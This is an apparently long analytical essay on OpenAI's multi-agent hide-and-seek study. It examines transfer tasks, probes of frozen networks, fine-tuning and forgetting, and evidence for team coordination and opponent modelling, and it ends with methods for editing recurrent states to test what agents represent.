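For each task, Baker and colleagues compared the hide-and-seek agent with an identical network that had random weights and with one that had count-based pretraining. In the usual form of count-based pretraining, an agent that reaches a state *s* receives

bonus = *β* / √*N*(*s*)

where *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to that state so far and *β* sets the scale. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first, so the agent does better by looking for something new.

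The definition of a state determines what counts as new. OpenAI tried counting only the positions of the boxes on the floor, then the full state given to the hide-and-seek agents. The resulting agents moved objects around with no apparent aim, and their interactions became less meaningful as the state became more complex.

Count-based agents still practice moving and pushing boxes, and their networks learn to process the same kinds of input. If hide-and-seek agents do better, the reason could be competition or a difference in the amount of pretraining.

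The researchers ran most of the comparisons three times, with different random seeds, and Construction from Blueprint six times because its results varied more. If *σ* is the standard deviation between runs, estimated from the runs themselves, an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the average extends about 1.69*σ* either way with three runs and 0.82*σ* with six. With three runs, a small difference between two kinds of agent could easily be due to chance.

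### Object Counting: a test of a frozen network

Object Counting is the only task in which the researchers froze the trained network. The agent stays in one place and watches six boxes move out of sight, each to the left or to the right. A small nonlinear classifier must then predict from the LSTM's recurrent state how many boxes went left. It must keep doing so for many steps after the last box disappears, when the agent's current input no longer contains the answer. The random baseline is the same kind of classifier trained on a frozen network with random weights.

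There are seven possible answers, from zero to six, so one in seven (14%) might seem to be the score expected by chance. But the answers are not equally common. If each box is equally likely to go either way, the probability that *k* boxes go left is

*P*(*k*) = C(6, *k*) / 2⁶

where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* boxes out of six. For *k* = 3 this is 20/64, so a classifier that always answers "three" is right 31% of the time without using the agent's memory at all. An accuracy of 25% would be well above one in seven and still worse than this constant answer. (The paper does not make this calculation.)

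Accuracy also gives little credit for partial memory. Suppose a network remembers which way some of the boxes went and has no information about the others. Under the same assumption, the best possible accuracy is:

| Boxes remembered | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 31% |
| 2 or 3 | 38% |
| 4 or 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 100% |

A network that remembers five of the six boxes is right only half the time, because the last box could have gone either way. Remembering only one box does not raise the score. It would therefore be useful to also report the average size of the classifier's error, since an error of one box is very different from an error of four.

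The network may not need to remember individual boxes, however. If all six are in view at once and moving at the same speed, let *v* be their average sideways velocity, with −1 for a box moving left and +1 for a box moving right. The number going left is then 3 − 3*v*. With two boxes going left and four going right, *v* is 1/3 and the formula gives 2. The hide-and-seek network averages its information about objects before passing it to the LSTM, so it could get the right answer by remembering something like this average. (This is an inference from the published architecture.)

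Baker and colleagues intended the task to measure object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. A correct count is only indirect evidence of this understanding, because the network could retain which way the boxes were moving without representing that they are still behind the walls.

Hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse on this task than count-based ones, though the comparison depends on which stage the hide-and-seek agents come from. Agents from stage one, when the game was still mostly running and chasing, did very well, but agents from later stages had lost the ability.

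One possible explanation is that this kind of memory helps seekers chase hiders. A seeker that loses sight of a hider behind a wall benefits from remembering which way it went, much as the classifier needs to know which way the boxes went. Once hiders spend most of the game inside a shelter, agents have less movement to remember, and training may repurpose that part of the network. This is speculation, and other explanations are possible. For example, later agents might store the count in a form that the small classifier cannot extract.

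*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) gives some indirect support to the idea that agents learn only the features they need. It trained hiders with different physical abilities and compared how well they played with how well their networks supported a separate visual task. Hiders that were too strong did not need to learn useful representations, while hiders with a well-chosen weakness learned richer features of their surroundings. Success in the game and the quality of the representation could therefore move in opposite directions, as they apparently did between stage one and the later stages of OpenAI's game.

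*Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019) describes a more tightly controlled test of memory for unseen objects, in an agent trained on a related game. After the agent had found a hidden object, the researchers made it turn once to the left or right and removed the object. They let it take four more actions, and saved its internal representation after the turn and after each action. For negative examples, they replayed the episode with the same actions but the object invisible throughout.

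Because the two versions follow the same path, a classifier cannot use the agent's past positions or actions to tell them apart. The researchers also tested the classifier in new scenes and on an object left out of its training. Matched paths matter less in Object Counting, because its agent does not move. But a test with new numbers of boxes, or with boxes moving at new speeds, would help show whether a correct answer reflects a general memory for objects.

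### Four tasks with further training

In the other four tasks, the agent has to act. The researchers reset the last layers of the network that chooses actions and of the critic that estimates future reward, then fine-tuned all the layers of both.

| Task | What the agent must do | Hide-and-seek agent compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find and lock one box among six rooms, then go back to the start | Learned faster and reached a higher final reward than both |
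| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in a hidden order, using ramps to cross between rooms | Learned faster and reached a higher final reward than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Learned faster and reached a higher final reward than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a fixed cylinder | Reached the same final reward as the randomly initialised network, but learned more slowly |

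The hide-and-seek agent had the advantage on three of the five tasks, but OpenAI said that hide-and-seek training did not drastically improve performance or learning speed.

*Lock and Return* is meant to test memory for a place. The agent receives its own position as numbers, so to remember where it started, it only has to store those coordinates and compare them with its current ones later. It also has to find its way through the rooms and operate the lock, so a higher reward could come from any of these abilities.

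The stage comparison has the same ambiguity. Fine-tuning a stage-six agent gave better results than fine-tuning a stage-one agent, and Baker and colleagues take the improvement on navigation tasks as a sign that memory improved during training. They may be right, but stage-six agents have also had far more practice moving through rooms, and they routinely lock ramps and boxes. To isolate memory, an experimenter could count only the episodes in which the agent locks the box and measure how close it then gets to its starting point.

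Performance on Lock and Return improved over the same stages in which performance on Object Counting got worse. Both tasks are supposed to involve memory, so the agents evidently did not just acquire a better or worse memory overall. Hide-and-seek may have continued to reward memory for places while making it less useful to remember which way objects had moved. But the tests also differ in method, since the network can change during only one of them.

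*Sequential Lock* makes heavier demands. A box locks only when its turn comes, and the agent has to discover the order by trying. If every order is equally likely, an agent that remembers which boxes have failed needs on average 2.5 attempts to find the first box, 2 for the second, 1.5 for the third and 1 for the last, for a total of 7. An agent that remembers which boxes it has locked but forgets its failures, and so picks at random among the rest, needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. (The calculation follows from the rules of the task.)

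Remembering failures thus saves an agent three attempts on average. The rooms have no doors, so the agent may also have to go over a ramp after each failure. An agent that had learned to use ramps quickly in hide-and-seek could therefore do better even without a better memory.

In *Construction from Blueprint*, the agent has eight boxes in an open room. The agent's advantage on this task shows that hide-and-seek could help with a task that involves handling objects. However, across the six stages, performance on the two construction tasks did not correlate with the agent's progress in hide-and-seek. If the advantage came from carefully placing boxes in the game, one would expect agents from stage two onwards, which build shelters, to do better than agents from stage one.

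In *Shelter Construction*, agents that started from the hide-and-seek network did slightly worse than agents that started from random weights, although this task should have shown a benefit most easily. Hiders build shelters in almost every game from stage two onwards, and the task supplies three long boxes, five cubes and a cylinder to protect. But a hider normally builds around itself and its teammates, and can use the existing walls and rooms. An agent used to closing a doorway and staying behind it has to unlearn part of that routine before it can enclose a cylinder.

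### Were the skills entangled?

OpenAI attributes these mixed results to the agents' skills being entangled and therefore hard to fine-tune. Baker and colleagues conjecture that the agents succeeded on three tasks by reusing features, such as a useful way of representing nearby boxes, and that doing better on the other two would have required reusing skills, such as the ability to build a shelter.

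If a hider's network contained a general skill for putting boxes around a location, with the location as a separate input, fine-tuning would only have to replace the hider's location with the cylinder's. In an entangled network, the same weights might control where to put the boxes, when to lock them and where the hider should stand. Any change that moved the boxes to the cylinder would also disturb the rest of the behaviour.

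This fits Shelter Construction fairly well but not Object Counting. In Object Counting, the agent takes no useful actions and the researchers do not fine-tune its network, so the task does not require reusing a skill, and a skill's resistance to fine-tuning cannot explain the result. A more natural reading is that by the later stages the network's features no longer contained the count in an easily readable form, though Baker and colleagues do not make this distinction. The conjecture must also explain why Construction from Blueprint, which requires the agent to move boxes to precise places, counts as a success of features rather than skills.

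The researchers inferred that the agents' skills were entangled from how slowly the agents learned tasks similar to what they already did in the game. They did not look inside the network for entangled skills. Later work makes the idea more precise and suggests ways to test it.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compared networks that produced exactly the same image but had learned to do so in different ways. Networks from an open-ended evolutionary process often had a separate part for each meaningful feature of the picture, while networks trained by ordinary gradient descent split features into pieces and mixed them together. A network's behaviour therefore does not show how easily someone could change one part of it. Likewise, watching a hider build an excellent shelter cannot establish that its network contains a reusable shelter-building skill.

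Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether this kind of disorganisation makes fine-tuning destructive. Their simplest example is the function *y* = |*x*|, which a well-organised network can compute as

*y* = *k* · [max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)]

with *k* = 1. Changing the single weight *k* changes the slope on both sides at once. They fine-tuned networks towards a new slope using only positive values of *x*, then back towards the original slope, and repeated the cycle many times. Negative values, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data, showed how much the network had forgotten.

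The organised networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and the same was true of networks that drew pictures. Training new networks to imitate the organised representations also reduced forgetting. This supports the view that the internal organisation matters, not just some other peculiarity of the networks. But even an organised network could break if the new slope was too far from the old one, because gradient descent then changed the weights in ways that did not preserve the symmetry.

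The result makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Lehman and Stanley worked with small networks, some built by hand and others bred by people who selected images they liked. They measured whether old abilities survived, whereas Baker and colleagues measured how quickly agents acquired new ones. If hide-and-seek and Shelter Construction are too different, even a well-organised skill might not have carried over.

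### Other reasons why a skill might fail to transfer

An agent can also lose a skill before it gets a chance to use it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes a task in which the agent reaches one part immediately and another only after mastering the first. The pretrained agent may already be good at the later part, but it rarely gets there early in fine-tuning. Meanwhile, the changes that help it at the beginning ruin its performance on the later part, so it has to relearn that part when it gets there.

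Something similar could have happened in Shelter Construction. Because its last layers are reset, the agent starts by choosing actions more or less at random. The training procedure suggests that it may spend a long time learning to approach and grab boxes, and that these early updates could damage the parts of the network that once helped it arrange boxes into a wall. In the 2024 study, methods that preserve earlier knowledge during fine-tuning improved performance in every environment and doubled the best previous score for a neural network on the dungeon game NetHack. If such a method also sped up learning in Shelter Construction, that would make forgetting a likely part of the problem.

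Resetting the last layer can cause damage even when the agent sees all the relevant situations. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses a simple network in which one layer computes features and a final layer combines them. Suppose each layer has one weight, the input is 1, the pretrained feature weight *B* is 1 and the correct answer is 2. The ideal final weight *v* is 2, but the researchers have reset it and it happens to start at −1. The output *vB* is then −1, an error of −3.

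For the loss ½(*vB* − 2)², a gradient step of size 0.1 changes *B* by

−0.1 × (−3) × (−1) = −0.3

so *B* falls from 1 to 0.7. The feature was already right, but fine-tuning has changed it to compensate for a bad final layer. In a larger network, this distortion affects some inputs more than others. The paper proves that, in its linear setting, full fine-tuning can therefore do worse on unfamiliar data than training only the final layer, even though it does better on familiar data. Training the final layer first and the whole network afterwards reduces the conflict.

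Baker and colleagues could have used the same two-step procedure for the four action tasks. If the hide-and-seek agent had then beaten the random network on Shelter Construction, the original result would have been due more to how they fine-tuned the agent than to how it stored its skills. The theory covers supervised learning in linear networks, so we can't use it to predict how much difference this would have made.

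*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) found a related difficulty in image classifiers. Neurons in neighbouring layers can adapt to each other during training, and the network is then hard to optimise if one layer is kept and the next is replaced. Transfer can also be poor for a separate reason, that the features are too specific to the old task. The benefits of transfer also shrank as the old and new tasks became less similar. That alone may explain the disappointing result on Shelter Construction, if enclosing a cylinder is less like hiding than it appears.

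OpenAI expected agents to develop more general skills as environments became more diverse and required them to use the same skill in more contexts. *AgentGarten* (2026), which returned to hide-and-seek, is loosely consistent with this. It placed a pretrained agent that could reason about past games and revise how it played in a version with one hider and one seeker. The agents developed tool-use strategies resembling the main milestones of the 2019 study without learning everything from scratch. But the transfer was from broad training to hide-and-seek, the reverse of OpenAI's tests, and the agents improved in a very different way. The result does not show whether a more diverse version of OpenAI's original training would have produced reusable skills.

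### What a learning curve can reveal

Faster learning on a new task does not always mean that an agent already knows something relevant, as experiments with image networks show.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned networks pretrained to classify photographs. They cut the images in the new tasks into blocks and shuffled them, shrinking the blocks until they were shuffling individual pixels. At that point the shapes and textures the networks had learned to detect were useless. Randomly initialized networks learned much more slowly as the blocks shrank, but the pretrained networks' learning speed stayed relatively stable. The researchers concluded that pretraining also helps by adapting a network to low-level statistics, such as how bright the pixels tend to be.

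*Transfusion* (2019), which studied networks for medical images, found that some of the gain in training speed came from the scale of the pretrained weights. New random weights with suitable averages and variances gave part of the benefit, though they contained none of the learned features. Pretraining can therefore speed up learning on a new task without giving the network any knowledge about that task.

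Hide-and-seek agents could have benefited in the same way, especially since their inputs have the same format in the new tasks. But the count-based baseline also had weights trained on similar inputs, and the hide-and-seek agent beat it on three tasks, so a general benefit of trained weights probably does not explain everything. It would still be worth testing a network with new random weights that match the means and variances of the hide-and-seek agent's weights in each layer. If that network learned Lock and Return as quickly, there would be little reason to attribute the hide-and-seek agent's speed to memory.

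A higher final reward is harder to explain as a head start, since a network trained from scratch will often catch up with one that only started in a better condition. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026), a pretrained reinforcement learning agent used its experience more than twice as efficiently as an agent trained from scratch, but both ended at about the same level. So the higher final rewards on three of OpenAI's tasks are better evidence of more than a head start than the faster learning is. They don't show what helped, however, and with a fixed amount of training, a slow learner may not have finished.

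A probe on a frozen network avoids much of this ambiguity because the network cannot learn anything new during the test. Suppose two agents are about to start Lock and Return. Agent A already keeps its starting position in its recurrent state throughout an episode. Agent B doesn't, but its network retains new information well and quickly learns to store the position when the task rewards it. B may have the better learning curve, particularly if A's new final layer is slow to use the stored position. A probe fitted before fine-tuning would find the starting position in A but not in B.

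As with the capture-the-flag probes, though, a frozen test can detect information that the agent never uses, and the nonlinear classifier in Object Counting can compute more of the answer itself than a linear one could. Fine-tuning requires the agent to act on the information. If an agent reliably reaches its starting point, it must have the position in a form that can guide movement, although it may have learned this during fine-tuning.

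Researchers can also measure how much of a network's original representation survives fine-tuning. Neyshabur and colleagues did this for networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical representations. The score was 0.62 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last group of layers, so the early features had largely survived and the later ones had changed almost entirely.

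The type of training matters as well. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning with models fine-tuned on example answers. On unrelated text from Wikipedia, the representations of the first group remained very similar to those of the original model, with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.56 for the second group. Both groups performed about equally well on the new task. (The score is not the same as the one for the X-ray networks, so the numbers are not directly comparable.)

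OpenAI's agents also learned their new tasks by reinforcement learning, but they were far smaller than language models and started with reset final layers, so their representations may have changed much more. Comparing the representations before and after fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning on the three successful tasks preserved more of what the network learned in hide-and-seek than fine-tuning on Shelter Construction did, as the idea of reused features implies.

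The most informative experiment for Lock and Return would combine probing with fine-tuning. An experimenter could fit a probe for the starting position to the hide-and-seek agent before fine-tuning and at several points during it, and do the same for the count-based and random networks. If the position was decodable from the start only in the hide-and-seek agent, and that agent also learned fastest, this would be fairly good evidence for a stored memory. If the position became decodable in all three at about the time each began to succeed, hide-and-seek training would have made the memory easier to learn but not supplied it.

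## Hide-and-seek: knowledge of seekers and teammates

OpenAI's five transfer tasks could reveal little about what the agents knew of each other, because each task had only one agent. The network still required data about other players, so Baker and colleagues gave it fake hiders with every value set to zero.

The tasks could test abilities that would help an agent keep track of a player, such as remembering which way something went, but an agent that remembers boxes well may not remember seekers well. The network processes boxes and agents with separate weights, which suggests that it could retain one kind of information and lose the other. A small change to Object Counting would have tested memory for a player directly. A single seeker could replace the six boxes and walk behind a wall to the left or right, and the classifier would predict which way it went.

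### What the teams did

All six stages of strategy appeared even in training with teams of one, so none of the strategies requires a teammate. Baker and colleagues nevertheless write that agents must learn to coordinate within their team at every stage. Teammates made a difference on maps without walls, where teams of one to three reached four stages and single agents reached only two. A lone hider on these maps used boxes as movable shields, perhaps because it had no time to enclose itself on every side.

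In the last stage, hiders try to lock all the boxes before the seekers can move. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues interpret this as larger teams dividing the labour. A hider that tracked its teammates could leave the boxes near them and lock others. But hiders that ignored each other would also lock more boxes in total, if only because they start in different places.

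Suppose a lone hider locks each box with probability *p*, and hiders in a team act exactly as they would alone. A pair misses a box only if both hiders miss it, so compared with a lone hider it locks

[1 − (1 − *p*)²] / *p* = 2 − *p*

times as many boxes. No team can lock more than all the boxes, so the 36% gain for three hiders means that *p* is at most 1/1.36, or about 0.74. Two hiders that ignored each other would then lock at least 26% more boxes than one, slightly more than the pairs in OpenAI's game did. With *p* at 0.72, the same reasoning gives gains of 28% for two hiders and 36% for three.

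The counts therefore don't require any division of labour. The calculation does assume that every box is equally easy to lock. If some were much harder to reach, hiders that ignored each other would overlap more, and a gain of 25% might then indicate some coordination. (The paper does not make this calculation.)

A second example comes from a simpler map with one room in a corner and two boxes inside it. One hider drags the ramp into the room, where the seekers can't use it. The other pulls a box out of a corner and passes it to its teammate. Baker and colleagues call the pass evidence of sophisticated coordination. The hider may have anticipated that its teammate would need the box to block a door. Or it may have learned to leave boxes near doors, while its teammate learned to pick up the nearest loose box. Baker and colleagues show one sample game and don't report how often this happened.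 An experimenter could test the two explanations by replaying the situation with the teammate somewhere else, because a hider that was only following a habit would leave the box in the same spot.

The most elaborate teamwork appeared in a variant where three hiders protect 50 food pellets from two seekers. Two hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner. The third followed at a distance, then grabbed a long box to help close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

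This looks like foresight about both teams. The hiders may have represented that the seekers would go for the food once they could move, and the third hider may have represented that its teammates would need to leave. But the seekers could not move while the hiders were trapping them, so the hiders could have treated the seekers as heavy objects that reduced their reward unless they were boxed into a corner.

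The escape route also has a simpler explanation. After the preparation phase, hiders lost reward for being too close to a wall. When the researchers removed this penalty, one hider stayed in the trap with the seekers, so the escape depended at least partly on the penalty. The third hider could have learned where to put its box from the penalty alone, without representing what its teammates were trying to do.

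### Inputs that could mislead a probe

Probes would have given more direct evidence of what the agents knew than watching the teams play, but only if they tested for information an agent had to remember, since a visible seeker's position is already in the agent's input.

Turning the hider away from the seeker would not solve this. The network would mask the seeker's exact position, but the hider's 30 range sensors point in all directions and would probably still detect a body behind it. A wall between the two agents would block both sources of information.

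Probing the critic could also be misleading, because OpenAI gave it information about hidden agents during training. Decoding a hidden seeker's position from the critic would again only recover an input, and would not show that the hider knew where the seeker was. The network that chooses the hider's actions has separate weights and never receives that information.

The critic affects the acting network through the *advantage*, a measure of how much better things went than expected. In simplified form,

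*A* = *G* − *V*

where *G* is the reward that followed an action and *V* is the critic's estimate. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a hider stays still behind a wall. It will go on to collect −20 if a seeker is just round the corner and +60 if the seeker is far away, and the two cases are equally common. A critic that can't see the seeker estimates +20 both times. In the first case the advantage is −40, so training discourages staying still, although the hider was only unlucky. In the second it is +40. These errors cancel out over many games, but they slow learning down. A critic that receives the seeker's position estimates −20 and +60 correctly, and both errors disappear.

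When the critic was limited to the agent's own view, training with the same computing budget never got past the third stage, ramp use. A critic with full information may also have helped the acting network learn to remember seekers by making the benefit of remembering them easier to detect, but it could not give a hider the seeker's location in any particular game.

### Following a seeker behind a wall

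A better test would start when a seeker passes behind a wall. The experimenter would record the hider's recurrent state at each step until the seeker reappeared, and fit a probe to predict the seeker's true position from that state. The test is easier during the preparation phase, because the seekers stand still and the position where the hider last saw them remains correct. Once the seekers can move, the hider has to update its record of where they are.

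The probe's error needs to be compared with the errors of simple guesses. Suppose a hider last sees a seeker at position (2, 3), moving right by 0.5 metres per step, and six steps later the seeker is at (5, 4). The last known position is wrong by 3.2 metres. Assuming constant velocity gives (5, 3), which is wrong by only 1 metre. A probe with an error of 2 metres would therefore be better than the last known position but worse than extrapolation.

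The probe might also do the extrapolation itself. If the recurrent state contains the seeker's last observed position *x* and velocity *v*, the seeker's position six steps later is roughly *x* + 6*v*. This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe fitted only to moments six steps after the seeker disappeared can compute it. A single linear probe fitted to all delays would have to multiply the velocity by the time elapsed, which is not a linear operation. Good predictions from that probe would therefore be better evidence that the network itself had updated the seeker's position.

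Delays longer than 10 steps would be especially informative. Training traces errors back through only 10 steps of the LSTM at a time, so, judging from the published training settings, it cannot directly reward storing a seeker's position for use 15 steps later. The network may still learn to retain information for longer, as the success of stage-one agents in Object Counting suggests.

The scores for visible and hidden seekers should stay separate, because high scores on visible seekers could make an average look impressive. *SkyNet* scored visible and hidden cards separately in its card game. Even its best representation allowed only weak predictions of the agent's own face-down cards, with an R² of 0.076.

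*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained agents to cook with a partner in the game Overcooked, then used linear probes to test whether their memory encoded traits such as the partner's speed or competence. It compared them with an agent that had no memory, one trained with a single partner, and one trained with many partners whose behaviour it could not influence. A similar hide-and-seek study could use a hider without an LSTM, one trained against a single fixed seeker, and one trained against seekers that follow prerecorded paths. The Overcooked study also changed partners' traits mid-episode to see whether the agent updated what it had encoded about them. In hide-and-seek, an experimenter could suddenly slow a seeker down.

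Intentions are harder to test because the game engine normally doesn't record them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) avoids this problem in a game of hide-and-seek between robots. The hider privately follows one strategy from a fixed list, and the seeker has to infer which one from partial observations. Because the true strategy is recorded, an experimenter could fit a probe for it. But the seeker is given the list in advance, so only its choice among those strategies would count as something it worked out.

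### Does a hider represent being seen?

Hiders in OpenAI's game lose reward when a seeker sees them, but none of their listed observations indicates whether a seeker can see them. Probing the network for this information would test whether the network infers it.

Seeing and being seen usually coincide, which makes them hard to test separately. If a hider can see a seeker, nothing blocks the line between them, so whether the seeker can see the hider depends only on which way the seeker is facing. A network that represented only whether a seeker was in front of the hider could do well on both questions.

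*Visual Hide and Seek* fitted probes of this kind to hiders that received a first-person image with a 120-degree field of view. Only the hider learned. The standard seeker followed a script. It approached the hider if the hider was in view, and otherwise went to where it had last seen the hider and then patrolled. The probes were logistic regressions on the hider's internal features, fitted to answer two questions. The table gives their accuracies, with those of probes on untrained networks in brackets.

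| Hider | Is the seeker in view? | Can the seeker see me? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8% (76.8%) | 75.2% (64.4%) |
| Faster | 89.7% (72.9%) | 77.9% (60.2%) |
| Slower | 83.5% (78.3%) | 81.1% (68.9%) |
| Against a seeker that searches at random | 96.4% (77.8%) | 94.6% (64.9%) |
| The same, on changing maps | 95.9% (79.1%) | 95.0% (71.2%) |
| Rewarded for staying out of sight | 95.8% (77.5%) | 94.9% (66.2%) |
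| Faster, and rewarded for staying out of sight | 78.1% (72.2%) | 63.2% (60.0%) |

Training improved both scores for every hider. An explicit reward for staying out of sight was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score on the second question. Hiders that faced a randomly searching seeker reached about 95% without that reward, while the fast hider that received it barely beat an untrained network.

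The highest scores, in the three rows near 95%, are the hardest to interpret because the answers to the two questions have almost the same accuracy. This would be expected if the network mostly detected whether the seeker was in view. The fast hider with the extra reward often watched the seeker from behind, when the two answers differ, and its score on the second question was the lowest of all. This interpretation is an inference from the scores and the described behaviour. Separate scores for moments when the seeker was in view but facing away would help test it.

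These hiders also had no memory. The network chose each action from the current image, so a hider with its back to the seeker could not tell whether it was still being watched. The standard hider learned to turn away from the seeker and run, which may be why its score on the second question was only 75%. The researchers attribute many of the hiders' failures to their inability to remember things such as where the seeker had been. OpenAI's hiders had an LSTM, so the same probe could have revealed more about them.

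The scripted seeker would also have made it possible to test whether a hider represents the seeker's beliefs. When the seeker loses sight of the hider, it goes to the hider's last known position, so the experimenter knows which position it is acting on. If a hider with memory has since moved, a probe could look for that old position in the hider's recurrent state. Finding it would not show whether the hider represented the seeker's mistaken belief or only where the seeker would go next.

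In a behavioural test from *The SocialAI School* (2023), an agent has to eat an apple while a peer is not looking. The test resembles experiments in which apes took only the food that a dominant male could not see. The trained agent did better than one whose observations left out the peer, so it was using information about the peer to decide when to eat. It did worse than an agent that had no peer to avoid.

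The agent could still succeed with a rule such as "don't eat when the peer faces this way", without representing what the peer sees. Comparing it with an agent that received the peer's position but not the direction it faced would at least show how much the original agent relied on the peer's gaze.

### Hidden objects and built-in opponents

*Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* uses more demanding probes, though they concern objects rather than players. In its game, Cache, a hider places a household object somewhere in a simulated home and a seeker looks for it. The researchers moved an object behind a pile of books and used a linear classifier to predict which part of the image it would occupy if the books were invisible. The classifier was right 64% of the time using the Cache agent's memory, compared with 59.6% using the best alternative and 50% by guessing.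 When it had to tell whether one object was inside another or behind it, it scored 71.5% with the Cache agent's memory and 63.4% with the best alternative.

The comparisons included an untrained network, an agent trained only to find objects, and joined features from the last four images without any learned memory. For the "inside or behind" question, the researchers also predicted the answer from the number of forward movements alone, because an object has to travel further to end up behind another. An equivalent check for a hidden seeker would use only the time since it disappeared.

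The seeker's memory for objects had a small effect on its behaviour. In the test where an object vanished after the seeker had found it and turned away, the seeker was more likely to turn back than one that had never seen the object there. The difference in log-odds was 0.08, enough to raise a 50% chance to 52%.

Tracking a hidden opponent would probably be harder, because a seeker behind a wall moves by itself. In the test with the books, the object apparently moved in the agent's own hand, so the agent could use its record of its own actions.

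The researchers built a model of the opponent into the Cache hider because they doubted that a standard recurrent network could do the reasoning needed to take another's perspective. Before choosing a place, the hider simulates a "mental" seeker that explores the hider's internal map, and counts the steps this seeker needs to find the object. In the homes used for training, human seekers found 77% of the agent's objects and 80% of those hidden by other people. In new homes, they found 90% of the agent's objects.

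Later work has often supplied information about the opponent in a similar way. *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling* (2021) trained robots to model an opponent's perspective and behaviour in hide-and-seek. The pursuer in *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025) receives the evader's last observed position, the time since that observation and an estimate of the evader's current position, which a separate module infers when the pursuer has no fresh observation. Such systems can show whether knowledge of an opponent helps an agent play. Testing whether agents acquire this knowledge without being given it would require looking for the same three quantities in the memory of an agent like OpenAI's.

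*AgentGarten* avoids one problem with OpenAI's game, because its agents receive first-person images and never object coordinates or the opponent's observations. But its agents are pretrained, so they may already have learned about hiding and searching from web data. To establish what they learned about opponents by playing, an experimenter would also need to run the same tests before their first game.

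## Later experiments that alter what was decoded about another agent

An experimenter can test whether an agent acts on a fact that a probe can decode by changing the agent's memory during a game. If the agent relies on a record of where its partner is heading, changing that record should make the agent behave as if the partner were heading somewhere else.

### Writing a false fact into the state

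The usual method reuses the probe. Its weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible states, and moving the state *h* in that direction raises the probe's score. The experimenter replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *w* / ‖*w*‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w* and *α* sets the size of the push. A positive *α* pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses this method to push a language model towards or away from traits such as risk-seeking.

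The toy probe from the first section, with weights of 4 and −1, gave the state (0.3, 0.6) a score of 0.20 for "my teammate has the flag". A push with *α* = 1 moves that state to about (1.27, 0.36) and raises the score to 0.94. The higher score is not evidence about the agent, because the push always raises the total by *α*‖*w*‖, here 4.1. Evidence that the agent uses this information would come from a change in its behavior, for instance if it turned back to defend as though its teammate had the flag.

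Any large push may disrupt a network, so the experimenter also needs to compare the results with pushes of the same length in random directions. In a state with hundreds of numbers, a random direction is nearly at right angles to *w*, so a push along it disturbs the network but barely changes the probe's score. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for recurrent networks that simulate an environment. An edit should start the intended course of events, not just change an immediate readout, and its effect should differ from what happens with no edit, a random edit or an edit towards the wrong target.

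In a game, one changed action alters what both players see and do afterwards. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that measuring only the immediate output can miss these later effects. An experimenter could copy the game at the moment of the push, then play it out with and without the push.

The complementary test is to remove the information:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*) *u*, with *u* = *w* / ‖*w*‖

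Removing the probe's direction leaves the state with no component along it. This tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction, while adding a direction tests whether it can change behaviour.

### Three conditions for a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The part's activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding draws these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and applies them to language models.

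A successful probe meets the first condition. To test the second, Harding would reduce the information, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether performance gets worse *in the expected way*. If a capture-the-flag agent can no longer tell that its teammate has the flag, it might run to the opponents' base to fetch the flag its teammate has already taken. If it runs into walls instead, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

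The test for the third condition starts with a case in which the agent fails. Suppose an opponent has tagged the teammate, but the agent's state still indicates that the teammate is carrying the flag, and the agent stays at home to defend. If correcting the state makes the agent go after the dropped flag, the old state was misrepresenting the situation.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts an information condition nearly identical to Harding's and conditions closely related to Harding's use condition, but rejects the misrepresentation condition. Harding includes it because misrepresentation is supposed to explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. The paper objects that neither explains anything by itself, so a test for representation doesn't need to include misrepresentation. It also argues that tying the conditions to a particular task makes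 the resulting claims less general.

The dispute may matter little for game-playing agents, since almost any record of another player could be wrong if the agent's observations were misleading. But errors are useful to an experimenter whether or not they belong in the definition. When the record is correct, the agent's behaviour fits both the record and the facts, so the agent might be getting the facts another way. When the record is wrong, the experimenter can see whether the behaviour matches the record or the facts.

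### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides a good template for such tests, although its agent plays alone. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in simulator for trying out moves in advance, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

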